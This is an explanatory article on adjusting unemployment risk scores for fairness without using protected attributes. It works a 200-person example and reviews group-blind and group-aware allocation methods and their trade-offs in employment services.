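# Adjusting risk scores for fairness without using protected attributes: who is assigned to which programme

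## How a risk score decides who gets which programme

A risk score is a predicted probability of a bad outcome, such as staying unemployed for more than a year. Public employment services, which help unemployed people back into work, compute these scores for the people who register with them and use them when allocating training, counselling and other support. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) reports that Australia, the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, do this.

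Fairness becomes an issue because the groups these agencies serve face different risks of long-term unemployment. In the Swiss records that Zezulka and Genin analysed, 43.6 per cent of women and 39.7 per cent of men became long-term unemployed. The gap was much wider between non-citizens (51.5 per cent) and citizens (35.7 per cent). A score that tracks these differences will on average be higher for women and non-citizens, so a rule that allocates places by score will treat the groups differently.

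Sex, race and nationality are protected attributes, which means that law or policy forbids or limits unequal treatment based on them. An agency that wants more equal assignments can adjust the scores or how it uses them. Under a group-aware rule, the agency uses the protected attribute to decide each case, for example by applying a different cut-off to each group. Under a group-blind rule, the designers may use the attribute to build the rule, but the agency does not use it to decide cases. Some researchers would leave the scores unadjusted and look instead at how the assignments affect people's lives.

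### From records to places

A risk score is based on records of people whose outcome the agency already knows. The Swiss records cover 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in 2003. They include each person's employment history, demographic details and local labour market, as well as their employment status over the next 36 months. Zezulka and Genin took the German-speaking cantons and marked everyone who stayed unemployed for twelve months after the start of a programme, or after an estimated start date for people who had no programme. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that estimates the probability of this outcome from a person's features. The same formula gives newcomers a score based on what the agency knows when they register.

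These scores are rough. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Swiss models were right for about 64 to 65 per cent of people, which is typical of such models internationally. Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021), in *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, compared three ways of labelling 33.8 per cent of new Flemish job seekers as high-risk. A lottery was right for 50.2 per cent of people, a rule that picked those with little education for 58.0 per cent, and the Flemish service's statistical model for 66.0 per cent.

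An agency uses a risk score to assign people to programmes by choosing a cut-off. It can fix the cut-off in advance, say at a 50 per cent risk, and then find places for everyone above it, or it can let the budget determine the cut-off. Van Landeghem and colleagues describe the model in Kentucky, which sorts claimants into twenty equal bands by predicted risk. The state invites the highest-risk band to a mandatory training programme, then the next band, and so on until the money runs out. Where to set the cut-off is a political choice, because a lower one reaches more people who need help but also pays for more people who would have managed alone.

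There is usually more than one programme, so a person's place on the priority list can also affect what kind of help they get. Zezulka and Genin simulated assignment by going down the list and giving each person a programme that still had room, either at random or the one with the best estimated effect for that person. The most effective Swiss programmes were also the smallest, so people near the top of the list had the best chance of getting into them.

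The programme effect is the difference a programme makes to a person's outcome, compared with no programme. In the Swiss estimates, vocational training, computer courses and language courses reduced long-term unemployment the most, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to stay unemployed, but not whether any available programme would help them.

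In practice, a risk score only partly determines who gets a place on a programme, because caseworkers also influence the decision. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that in Flanders the algorithm assigned only a small fraction of their sample to counselling. The counsellors also seemed to know things about people's job prospects that the score did not capture.

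### One score, opposite policies

The Flemish employment service, VDAB, has used its scores to help caseworkers and managers decide whom to contact first, with priority for the people at highest risk. Slides by its labour-market adviser show that it still sorts job seekers with an AI model (Perrett (2025), in *Pitstop*). In September 2025, 18 per cent of job seekers without work were in the band closest to the labour market, with a more than 50 per cent chance of finding work within six months. Another 28 per cent were in the middle band, which combines people with a 35 to 50 per cent chance and people in training or a preparatory programme. The remaining 54 per cent had a chance below 35 per cent, health or welfare problems that had to be dealt with first, or both.

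Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to use a similar prediction quite differently. Its system, AMAS, sorted people into three groups. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed these groups from technical and policy documents. The high-prospect group had a better than 66 per cent chance of at least three months' work within the next seven months. The low-prospect group had a chance below 25 per cent of at least six months' work within two years. Everyone else fell in the middle group, where the AMS planned to spend the money. It argued that expensive programmes do little for the hiring chances of people in the other two groups. It expected people with high prospects to find work anyway, and planned to send those with low prospects to an external institution for supervision. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the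 Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for the low group than for the middle one.

AMAS used protected attributes openly. The country's Supreme Administrative Court listed its inputs as age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the person's case with the AMS had lasted (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). Advisers were to discuss the result with the job seeker and make the final decision. The system never went into regular use. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020 and a court annulled the ban five years later, but the AMS had by then deleted everything and said it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMAS remains the standard example of its kind of design.

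The Flemish approach prioritises everyone with a risk score R ≥ c, lowering c until capacity is used up. Zezulka and Genin simplify the Austrian approach to l < R < h, so that support goes to people whose risk is neither too low nor too high. The actual Austrian plan used two predictions over two time spans, but the simplified rule captures how it differs from the Flemish approach.

The effect of a wrong label depends on the policy. Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, found that when the Flemish model was at its most accurate, job seekers of foreign origin who did find a job were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been wrongly labelled high-risk. Under the Flemish policy, people wrongly labelled this way are contacted early when they could have done without it, whereas a policy that withholds support from those with the worst prospects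 would deny them help. Zezulka and Genin conclude that it often makes no sense to call a predictor fair or unfair without knowing the policy it is used for.

### An example with 200 people

In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men register as unemployed, and the agency has 90 places in a single programme. Each person belongs to one of four types, which can represent combinations of work history, education and region. Risk depends only on type, and the agency's score equals each person's true risk.

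| Type | Risk of long-term unemployment | Women | Men | Places when the highest risk goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 0.65 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 0.50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Ranking by risk gives the 90 places to everyone of types A and B, 60 women and 30 men. If the programme has no effect, the agency can expect 50 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.65 = 61 of them to become long-term unemployed. The programme reaches these cases but does not necessarily prevent them. A lottery for the same places would reach about 44 of the 98 cases expected in the whole population.

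A policy like Austria's could pass over type A as too hard to place and type D as able to manage alone. Types B and C exactly fill the 90 places, so with the same scores as before, the programme now takes 30 women and 60 men and reaches 51 expected cases.

### Measures of fairness

Let S be the protected attribute, T = 1 if a person gets a place, and Y = 1 if the person would become long-term unemployed without the programme. P(T = 1 | S = s) is then the share of group s that gets a place.

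Statistical parity requires this share to be the same in every group. In the example it is 60 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men, so ranking by risk does not meet this requirement.

Equal opportunity applies only to people who would have the bad outcome, and requires P(T = 1 | Y = 1, S = s) to be the same in every group. In the example, 41 of the 52 expected cases among the women are in types A and B, so 79 per cent of the women who would become long-term unemployed get a place. Among the men, 20 of the 46 expected cases are in those types, or 43 per cent. Equalised odds also requires P(T = 1 | Y = 0, S = s), the probability of getting a place for everyone else, to be the same in every group. Of the women who would have found work in time, 40 per cent get a place, against 19 per cent of such men. The Flemish figure of 2.6 is the ratio between two groups' values of this second probability.

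A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the bad outcome is equally common in each group and its frequency matches the score, so that P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = s) = r. The scores in the example are perfectly calibrated, since a type B woman and a type B man both have a score of 0.65 and a risk of 0.65. Precision, P(Y = 1 | T = 1), is the share of selected people who would have had the bad outcome. It is 68 per cent overall (61 of 90), and nearly the same for women (41 of 60) and men (20 of 30). A score can therefore be calibrated for both groups and still produce very unequal assignments. The pattern is milder in the Swiss data, where the unadjusted scores were approximately calibrated for both sexes, but the share of people above the 0.5 cut-off was 11.6 percentage points higher among women than among men.

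Much of the literature states these conditions for the score itself, using ⊥ for statistical independence. "Independence" is R ⊥ S, the counterpart of statistical parity. "Separation" is R ⊥ S | Y, and a score that satisfies it meets equalised odds at any common cut-off. "Sufficiency" is Y ⊥ S | R, which is calibration without the requirement that the score equal the actual frequency.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) compares independence and separation for job seekers. Independence treats everyone as having the same claim on support, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that women's chances of returning to work are structurally different. Separation allows for such differences because it requires only that error rates be equal across groups. Papers differ in which outcome they call "positive", so their false positives are not directly comparable.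 Achterhold and colleagues use finding work as the positive outcome, so their false positive is a person who needs support and is refused it. Zezulka and Genin use long-term unemployment, which makes the same person a false negative.

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes action fairness, which is useful when there are several programmes, from value fairness, which is useful when results matter more than places. A rule is action fair if the assigned programme T, which can now be any programme on the menu, is statistically independent of the protected attribute S (T ⊥ S). This is statistical parity for every programme at once. A rule is value fair if the outcomes that follow from its assignments are fairly distributed across groups. Value fairness allows very unequal assignments if they make outcomes more equal.

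Y(d) is a person's outcome under programme d, where d = 0 means no programme. The programme effect is Y(d) − Y(0). A rule π assigns each person to a programme, or to none, based on their features X. Its policy value, V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], is the average outcome expected if everyone is assigned by that rule. Bearth and colleagues measure outcomes by employment, so in their work a higher value is better.

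Action and value fairness can easily conflict. Suppose that in the example the programme cuts every participant's risk by 0.10. The expected number of long-term unemployed women falls from 52 to 46 and the number of men from 46 to 43, so the gap between the sexes shrinks from 6 to 3 because women got twice as many places. Action fairness can also be the wrong goal. Bearth and colleagues point to local-language courses, where equal shares of natives and foreigners would put native speakers in a class that only keeps them out of work longer.

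### Before, during and after training

An agency can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before the model learns from them, for instance by altering some recorded outcomes, reweighting people, or transforming features so that they carry less information about the protected attribute. In-processing changes how the model learns. Zezulka and Genin, for example, fitted regressions under a constraint that pushed the scores towards statistical parity or equal opportunity, which made the distribution of women's scores more like that of men's.

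Post-processing changes a finished model's scores or decisions without changing the model itself. It suits an agency that cannot retrain its model or that bought it from someone else. Two examples are adding the same amount to every man's score and giving men a lower cut-off. Both keep the within-group order, which is the ranking of people in the same group by predicted risk, so a man ranked above another man stays above him. An adjustment that depends on something other than group membership, such as whether a person has a career gap, can reverse the order of two men, or of two women, even though their risks have not changed.

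The stage at which an agency intervenes does not determine whether the final rule is blind. Applying a separate cut-off for men, a form of post-processing, requires knowing each person's sex, while some pre-processing methods use sex only to prepare the training data.

### What it means to exclude the attribute

A statement that a system "does not use sex" can mean three quite different things.

The plainest meaning of "without using protected attributes" is that the designers dropped sex from the inputs. In the example this changes nothing, because risk depends only on type, and a model trained without sex produces the same scores and the same 60 women and 30 men. Type is a proxy, a permitted feature that partly reveals the protected attribute, since 80 per cent of type A are women and 80 per cent of type C are men. Real features such as a career gap or part-time work can also be proxies.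 If sex also affects the risk directly, a model without it will tend to attribute part of that effect to features correlated with sex.

AMAS is an extreme case because its variable for care duties counted only for women. The head of the AMS defended this choice by saying that such duties had minimal impact on men's job prospects. Deleting the column for sex would have left the variable in place, and it would still have applied only to women.

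Checking features one at a time is not enough to find proxies either. Suppose half the women and half the men have worked part-time, and half of each have worked in retail. Knowing only one of these facts about a person doesn't help predict their sex. But if every woman has done both or neither, and every man has done exactly one, knowing both facts identifies a person's sex with certainty.

Designers can also use the protected attribute to build the adjustment without using it to decide individual cases. Bearth and colleagues describe one such method by Kamiran and Calders. It predicts outcomes with all features, including the protected one, and then changes the recorded outcomes of people close to the decision boundary until outcome rates are equal across groups. Finally, it trains a new model on the altered records without the protected attribute. If that attribute is sex, the rule does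 not require a job seeker's sex as an input, although designers used the sex of everyone in the training data to build it. This is a group-blind rule, and most of the dispute about blind adjustment concerns rules of this type.

The last meaning is that the assignments are independent of the attribute, even though the rule uses it. Bearth and colleagues' own method aims at this. It replaces each feature with the person's rank within their own group, then converts that rank back to the scale of the whole population. For example, a woman whose months of past employment put her at the 60th percentile among women is treated like someone at the 60th percentile overall. In symbols, the adjusted feature is F⁻¹(F(x | s)), where F(x | s) is the share of group s with a value of x or less, and F⁻¹ turns a share back into a value for the whole population. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no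 questions, then assigns programmes from the adjusted features. To keep the questions understandable, they translate the thresholds back into ordinary units. This produces a separate tree for each group, so an adviser has to know a person's group to pick the right one.

Such a rule satisfies action fairness if the adjusted features are jointly independent of the protected attribute. In their Swiss application, Bearth and colleagues adjusted each feature separately because a joint adjustment is very hard to estimate. Combinations of features, such as part-time work and retail, may therefore still reveal a person's group.

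## The case for adjusting scores with a rule that does not see the group

In the example with 200 people, an agency that wants equal shares could set a separate cut-off for each sex. It would then turn away most type B women while accepting every type B man, although both groups have the same work history and the same 65 per cent risk. A group-blind rule avoids this because it gives everyone with the same record the same adjusted score. An adviser can also explain any decision without mentioning the person's sex.

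The agency may also lack the protected attribute when it has to decide. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, cite privacy protection as a common reason, and Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, add that the law may forbid its use. Employment services usually know a person's sex and nationality, so for them this argument matters most for attributes such as race, religion or family origin. Designers still need the attribute to build the rule, although Chen and colleagues note that a third party can supply the model that estimates group membership.

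Not using the attribute does little by itself to equalise the shares, and an agency also has to counteract the proxies. *CAFP* (2026) describes a method for models that take the attribute as an input. The method runs the model once for each value, for instance as if the person were a woman and then as if they were a man, and averages the predictions, so the result no longer depends directly on sex. The model in the example never used sex, so averaging would leave the numbers at 60 women and 30 men.

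Among rules that see only a person's record, a single formula reaches the most expected cases for a given number of places and a given permitted gap between the groups. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, trace it to Menon and Williamson (2018) and later authors. Most newer methods extend it to other kinds of equality, more groups or more options.

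### Deriving the selection formula

Let x be a person's record without the protected attribute, r(x) the estimated risk for that record, and q(x) the probability that the rule gives a person with that record a place. Under an ordinary cut-off, q(x) is 0 or 1. If q(x) is between 0 and 1, a random draw decides whether the person gets a place.

The agency estimates r(x) as before. It then trains a second model to predict sex from the record, which gives P(women | x), the share of women among people with record x. From this it calculates

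Δ(x) = P(women | x)/P(women) − P(men | x)/P(men).

By Bayes' rule, P(women | x)/P(women) equals P(x | women)/P(x). So Δ(x) is positive for records that are more common among women, negative for those more common among men, and zero for those that carry no information about sex.

Bayes' rule also turns statistical parity into a condition on records. The share of women who get a place is the average of q(x) × P(women | x)/P(women) over the whole population, and the same holds for men. Subtracting one from the other gives

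P(T = 1 | women) − P(T = 1 | men) = E[q(X)Δ(X)].

The agency can calculate the right-hand side without knowing anyone's sex, provided its estimates are good.

It wants to reach as many expected cases as possible, so it maximises E[q(X)r(X)]. It faces two constraints: E[q(X)] must match the number of places, and E[q(X)Δ(X)] must be zero. The standard way to handle constraints is to put a price on each. With a price t for each place and a price k for each unit of imbalance, the agency maximises

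E[q(X)(r(X) − kΔ(X) − t)].

Every record contributes its own term to this average, so the agency can decide record by record. It should give a place whenever the inner bracket is positive, which means whenever

r(x) − k × [P(women | x)/P(women) − P(men | x)/P(men)] > t.

Where the two sides are equal, the agency can draw lots. To find k and t, it can start with k = 0, lower t until the places are full, and compare the shares of women and men. If the share of women is larger, it raises k and tries again.

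Many published methods maximise accuracy rather than the number of cases reached. With a fixed number of places, the two goals coincide, because moving a place from someone who would have found work to someone who would not corrects two errors.

### The example solved

In the example, P(women) and P(men) are both 0.5. Type A is 80 per cent women, so its Δ is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2. Type C is 80 per cent men, so its Δ is −1.2. Types B and D have equal shares of women and men, so their Δ is 0. The solution is k = 1/12 and t = 0.60.

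| Type | Risk | Δ | Adjusted score | Women with a place | Men with a place | Expected cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 20 | 5 | 17.5 |
| B | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| C | 0.50 | −1.2 | 0.60 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 45 | 45 | 56 |

The adjustment lowers type A's score and raises type C's until the two are equal. Everyone of type B gets a place, which leaves 50 places for the 100 people of types A and C, so half of each type get a place. The fractions have to be equal because type A has 30 more women than men and type C has 30 more men than women.

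The rule reaches 56 expected cases, five fewer than ranking by risk and about 12 more than a lottery. The value of k shows how many expected cases the agency loses by slightly narrowing the gap between the sexes. In this population, the agency can reach one more case for every 6 percentage points of gap it permits. It would reach 57 with 48 women and 42 men, and 61 with the original 60 women and 30 men.

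The draw is essential because no rule that gives everyone of the same type the same answer could fill exactly 90 places and give equal shares. If k were slightly smaller, all of type A would come before type C, and the places would again go to 60 women and 30 men. If k were slightly larger, they would go to 30 women and 60 men.

When a blind rule breaks ties at random, it treats people with the same record alike only in giving them the same chance, and they may still get different answers. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) concede that people may find this unfair and suggest tolerating a small gap between groups to avoid it. Exact ties are rare in detailed records, so the random draw decides few cases. In their experiments, Xian and Zhao broke ties by adding random noise about one ten-thousandth the size of the scores.

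### From the formula to working algorithms

An equivalent formula leaves the risk unchanged and gives each person their own cut-off. Xian and Zhao show that, for statistical parity, each group has one value and a person's cut-off is the average of these values, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group. In the example, the value is 0.77 for women and 0.43 for men. A type A person, who has an 80 per cent chance of being a woman, therefore has a cut-off of 0.70. The cut-off is 0.60 for a type B person and 0.50 for a type C person.

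Chen and colleagues start from the decisions of an unadjusted model with a cut-off of 0.5 and ask which ones to reverse. Reversing a decision costs little accuracy if the model was unsure, and it helps most if the record is much more common in one group. Their "bias score" divides the second quantity by the first. For statistical parity it is

s(x) = ±Δ(x) / (2p − 1),

where p is the model's probability for the outcome it predicted, and the sign is positive for people it selected and negative for people it rejected. Suppose two selected people both have Δ = 1.2. The one with a risk of 0.55 has a bias score of 1.2/0.10 = 12, and the one with a risk of 0.70 has a score of 1.2/0.40 = 3, so the algorithm reverses the first decision before the second. Reversing every decision above a certain bias score gives the same result as the selection formula with t fixed at 0.5. To find the threshold, Chen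 and colleagues try each bias score in a validation sample and keep the most accurate rule whose gap is small enough. An agency with a fixed budget would also have to adjust t, because their version does not control how many people it selects.

Equal opportunity requires only a small change to the calculation. The agency calculates Δ among people who would have the bad outcome and multiplies it by the risk, since only those people count towards this measure. In the example, the best blind rule would select all of type B, 51 per cent of type A and 49 per cent of type C, and would reach 57 per cent of the expected cases in each sex. This assignment is almost the same as under statistical parity, but the two can differ greatly in other populations.

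Equalised odds involves two gaps, so Chen and colleagues calculate two bias scores for each person, s₀(x) and s₁(x). They reverse a decision if a₀s₀(x) + a₁s₁(x) > 1, choosing the weights a₀ and a₁ on validation data. This requires a model of four combinations of sex and outcome, such as "woman who stays unemployed" and "man who finds work". In a simulation, some decisions that the rule reversed when the permitted gap was 0.15 were not reversed when it was only 0.01. Under equalised odds, the rule therefore does not reverse decisions in a fixed order as the permitted gap shrinks.

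Xian and Zhao's algorithm, LinearPost, covers all three criteria and any number of groups. It assigns a loss to each possible decision for each person, adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the person's estimated group probabilities, and picks the decision with the lowest total. These adjustments come from a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and play the same role as k. Once the agency has its two prediction models, it can fit the adjustments using only people's records, without their outcomes or protected attributes. This is useful for long-term unemployment because the agency can use the records of people who registered this month without waiting a year to learn what happened to them.

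Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost without access to the protected attribute on four public datasets about income, reoffending and occupations. It gave the best combination of accuracy and equality in most comparisons with other post-processing methods. Methods that impose equality during training were sometimes more accurate, but they usually could not reduce the gaps between groups as far. Models that used the attribute were generally more accurate than those that did not, and post-processing them led to smaller gaps in most cases. None of the four tasks involved allocating support.

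Because the adjustment uses only predicted probabilities, it also suits a model that the agency bought and cannot inspect. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) applied this approach to large language models, including GPT-4o, whose internal workings are closed to outsiders. They prompted the models to predict both the outcome and the protected attribute, for instance a person's race given an assumed income. They then used labelled examples to correct the predicted probabilities, and trained a small fair classifier on the corrected probabilities. With little training data, this worked better than training a fair classifier from scratch on the original features.

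Other agencies may prefer to build the adjustment into a new model. Training algorithms usually replace errors and fairness gaps with smooth approximations, because the true quantities jump whenever a decision flips. Song and colleagues worked out when a model trained this way still learns the best rule. The approximations for accuracy and fairness have to be compatible, so two that are each sensible on their own can still lead to the wrong decisions when used together.

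### Adjusting the scores themselves

The selection formula equalises shares for one number of places. If the budget changes, the agency may need a new k as well as a new t, and Xian and Zhao list this as a limitation of their method. The problem does not show up in the example because k = 1/12 happens to work there for any number of places. An agency like Kentucky's, which goes down its list until the money runs out, would do better with scores that have the same distribution in every group, since any cut-off then selects the same share of each group.

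Divol and Gaucher studied how to produce such scores without reading the attribute while changing the original scores as little as possible in squared error. When the agency knows each person's group, a quantile adjustment achieves the smallest change. The solution is more complicated without that knowledge, but they proved that, for two groups and under mild conditions, the best adjusted score depends on only two numbers, r(x) and Δ(x).

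Their solution comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. One side consists of people whose records are more common among women, and the other of people whose records are more common among men. The method matches people across the two sides and gives each matched pair a common score. For two people with risks r₁ and r₂, this score is

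(|Δ₂|r₁ + |Δ₁|r₂) / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).

The person whose record is less informative about their group moves less, because it takes more people like that to offset a given imbalance, and moving them all would change scores more in total. People with Δ = 0 keep their scores. In the example, type A pairs with type C, and both move to the midpoint, 0.60, because their Δs are equally large. This gives the same adjusted scores as the table.

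The two approaches do not always agree. Putting a cut-off on the adjusted scores gives the best selection for every number of places only if the best selections are nested, meaning that anyone selected when there are few places is also selected when there are more. Divol and Gaucher constructed cases where they are not. An agency then has to choose between one list that is fair at every cut-off and a separate, more accurate rule for each budget. Divol and Gaucher also found that the best adjusted scores can change the order of people within the same group.

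Their theorem gives no simple way to find the pairs. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024) offered a practical method in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*. They restrict scores to a grid of evenly spaced values, so that parity becomes a finite list of conditions requiring each value to be equally common in every group. The algorithm gives each person a value at random, with probabilities that favour values close to the original prediction. It learns these probabilities from a stream of records without outcomes, and does not have to store the records. A finer grid allows more accurate scores but adds more conditions.

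Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, extended the transport approach to partial adjustments, for agencies that would accept some remaining gap in exchange for more accurate scores. They compared two ways of penalising the gap. One moves matched people's scores part of the way towards a common score. The other moves them all the way if the change needed is small enough, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. On data about law students' grades and local crime rates, their algorithm matched or outperformed earlier blind methods and ran up to 28 times as fast as a grid-based one.

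Narrowing the gap in scores may not narrow the gap in assignments, however. In the example, an adjustment that halves the distance between types A and C would put them at 0.65 and 0.55. Types A and B would then share the top score and fill all 90 places, so the agency would still select 60 women and 30 men. An agency with a fixed number of places therefore has to check the gap in assignments as well as the gap in scores.

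### More groups and more programmes

An agency may want equal shares by sex and citizenship at once. Even if shares are equal for women and men, and for citizens and foreigners, foreign women can still have a low share. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, therefore treat each combination as its own group, so two sexes and two citizenship categories make four groups. Equal shares in all four imply equality on each attribute separately. The best blind rule still compares the risk with an individual cut-off, which now depends on a weighted sum of four group probabilities. Their method also lets the agency limit the ratio of a group's selection rate to the overall rate, instead of the difference between them. Each new attribute multiplies the number of groups, and the smallest groups soon contain too few people for reliable estimates.

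With several programmes, the agency has to choose an option for each person. Computer scientists call this a multi-class problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived the best blind rule for it. For statistical parity, the rule calculates

βᵢ(x) = ηᵢ(x) + Σₛ λᵢₛ(1 − P(s | x)/P(s))

for each option i and picks the option with the highest value. Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability that option i is the correct one, s runs over the groups, and the λs are prices like k, one for each combination of option and group. If too few women receive option i, its price for women changes so that the option becomes more attractive for records common among women.

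Earlier proofs assumed that scores vary continuously, which is false in a population with only four types. Zhang and colleagues assume only that some rule satisfies the fairness condition, and giving everyone the same option always satisfies it. They also offer a version that picks options at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βᵢ(x)/τ). With a small τ, the rule is almost certain to pick the best option, while a larger τ makes the rule easier to fit.

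An employment service could not apply this directly, because its records contain no "correct" programme for each person. They show how someone fared in the programme they attended, but not how they would have fared in the others. The service would have to replace ηᵢ(x) with an estimate of the person's chance of finding work after programme i, and add a penalty for each programme to keep demand within its capacity. The derivation still holds, and LinearPost already accepts any loss for each option, but the estimates would be much less certain than in an ordinary classification task.

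### Why guessing the group does not work

The agency already estimates P(women | x), so it could guess each person's sex and apply separate cut-offs to the guessed groups, but this would not select equal shares of women and men. In the example, it would classify type A as women and type C as men, and toss a coin for types B and D, giving two guessed groups of 100 people each. If each group received 45 places in order of risk, the agency would select 45 people of type A from the first, and 20 of type B and 25 of type C from the second. These 90 people would be 51 women and 39 men. The agency would also have decided between type B applicants by a coin toss about their sex.

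The method fails because it treats an 80 per cent probability as a certainty. It counts the ten men of type A as women and the ten women of type C as men. The selection formula avoids this error by counting each type A person as 80 per cent woman and 20 per cent man, which gives the right totals even though it is wrong about every individual.

Generali Lince and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Scores that are independent of the guessed group can still depend on the true group, and a rule that achieves parity when given the true group can fail to do so when given guesses. In one example they constructed, scores range evenly from 0 to 1 in the first group and from 0.5 to 1 in the second. A group-aware adjustment puts half of each group above 0.625. The best guess for anyone with an original score above 0.5 is the second group. Using these guesses, the same adjustment puts 25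 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second above 0.625. In their simulations, guessing also left a gap between the groups, and on the crime data it gave a worse balance of accuracy and equality than the grid method.

If a record contains an unreliable indication of someone's origin, the agency can still include it in x as one more feature and use it to estimate P(group | x). Generali Lince and colleagues show that their formula then ranges from the blind rule, when the indication is pure noise, to the group-aware rule, when it is perfectly accurate.

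### How errors in the group estimate carry over

The selection formula achieves parity only if the estimates of P(women | x) are right. Suppose the agency's model estimates the share of women in type A as 70 per cent instead of 80, and everything else is correct. The fitted rule would then select 60 per cent of type A and 40 per cent of type C. According to the model, this selects 45 women and 45 men, but it actually selects 48 women and 42 men.

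LinearPost reduces this particular error by dividing by the average of its own estimates instead of the known share of women. That would bring the gap below one percentage point. Xian and Zhao's general guarantee is looser. The true gap cannot exceed the permitted gap plus an error term, which measures how far the estimated ratios P(group | x)/P(group) are from the true ones on average. Here that term is about 9 percentage points.

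Errors can also make the rule less accurate, especially when the agency demands almost exact equality. Xian and Zhao's bound on the extra loss grows with ε/(α + ε), where ε is the error term and α the permitted gap. If α is much larger than ε, the loss stays small, but as α approaches zero, even a slight error can cause a large loss. They constructed a case in which the loss is about this large, so a better proof could not lower the bound much.

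The group estimates do not have to be right for every record. If some type A records have a 0.9 probability of belonging to a woman and an equal number have a 0.7 probability, estimating 0.8 for all of them does no harm, because the rule treats these people the same and the errors cancel. Xian and Zhao show that the rule can reach exact parity if the estimates are right on average among people with the same risk and the same estimated group probabilities. This condition is a form of multicalibration, or calibration within many subgroups at once. In their experiments, calibrating the estimates first often reduced the gap or improved accuracy, but not on every dataset.

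Small groups remain difficult even with good models. Part of the gap comes from fitting the rule to a limited sample. This part shrinks with the square root of the number of records, but Xian and Zhao's bound on it is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so the bound is ten times as large for a group that makes up 5 per cent of job seekers as for one that makes up half.

An agency that does not record the attribute will also struggle to notice these errors. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) recommends using inferred groups to estimate gaps when demographic data are incomplete, but warns that they add some error. According to research reviewed in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), this error grows as the proxy becomes less accurate and as the true gap widens. In the example with the wrong estimate for type A, an audit based on the same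 model would show perfect parity even though men are three places short. To discover the shortfall, the agency would need at least a sample of people whose sex it knows.

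## The case for using the protected attribute openly

An employment service that records everyone's sex can rank the women and the men separately and take people from the top of each list. It does not have to guess sex from work history, so errors in guessing don't matter. Supporters of group-aware rules argue that an agency that wants equal assignments should do this openly, because it keeps the order within each group and gives up as few expected cases as possible.

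Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that separate cut-offs for women and men are the most accurate way to achieve statistical parity. Suppose the agency has decided how many women and how many men will get a place. It reaches the most expected cases by choosing the women with the highest risks and the men with the highest risks. A rule that ignores sex but selects the same numbers can at best pick the same people, because any other choice passes over someone for a person of the same sex with a lower risk. The argument also holds when the total number of places is fixed, and the same reasoning covers rules that permit some gap between the sexes.

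Lipton and colleagues also think that policymakers can reason about cut-offs more easily than about the technical settings of a blind method. A minister can look at cut-offs of 0.65 for women and 0.50 for men and decide whether the difference is acceptable. But the proof assumes that the agency knows the true risks. If it has few records for one group, its ranking of people in that group may be poor, and separate cut-offs do not fix that.

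### Separate cut-offs

To achieve statistical parity, the agency takes the same share from the top of each list. In the example with 200 people and 90 places, it takes the 45 women and the 45 men with the highest risks.

| Type | Risk | Women with a place | Men with a place | Expected cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 35 |
| B | 0.65 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 16.25 |
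| C | 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 40 | 7.5 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 45 | 45 | 58.75 |

The cut-off is 0.65 for women and 0.50 for men, and the agency draws lots among people exactly at their cut-off. The rule reaches 58.75 expected cases, compared with 61 for ranking everyone by risk and 56 for the best blind rule.

The difference comes from whose places the agency moves. Starting from the ranking by risk, separate cut-offs move 15 places from type B women to type C men. Each move loses 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 of a case. Under the blind rule, the agency cannot single out women, so it moves 25 places from type A to type C, losing 0.20 of a case each time. Five of the people who lose a place are men and five of those who gain one are women, so the 25 moves shift a net total of only 15 places from women to men. The blind rule also breaks the order of risk within each sex. For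 example, 20 type A women miss out while five type C women, whose risk is 20 percentage points lower, get a place.

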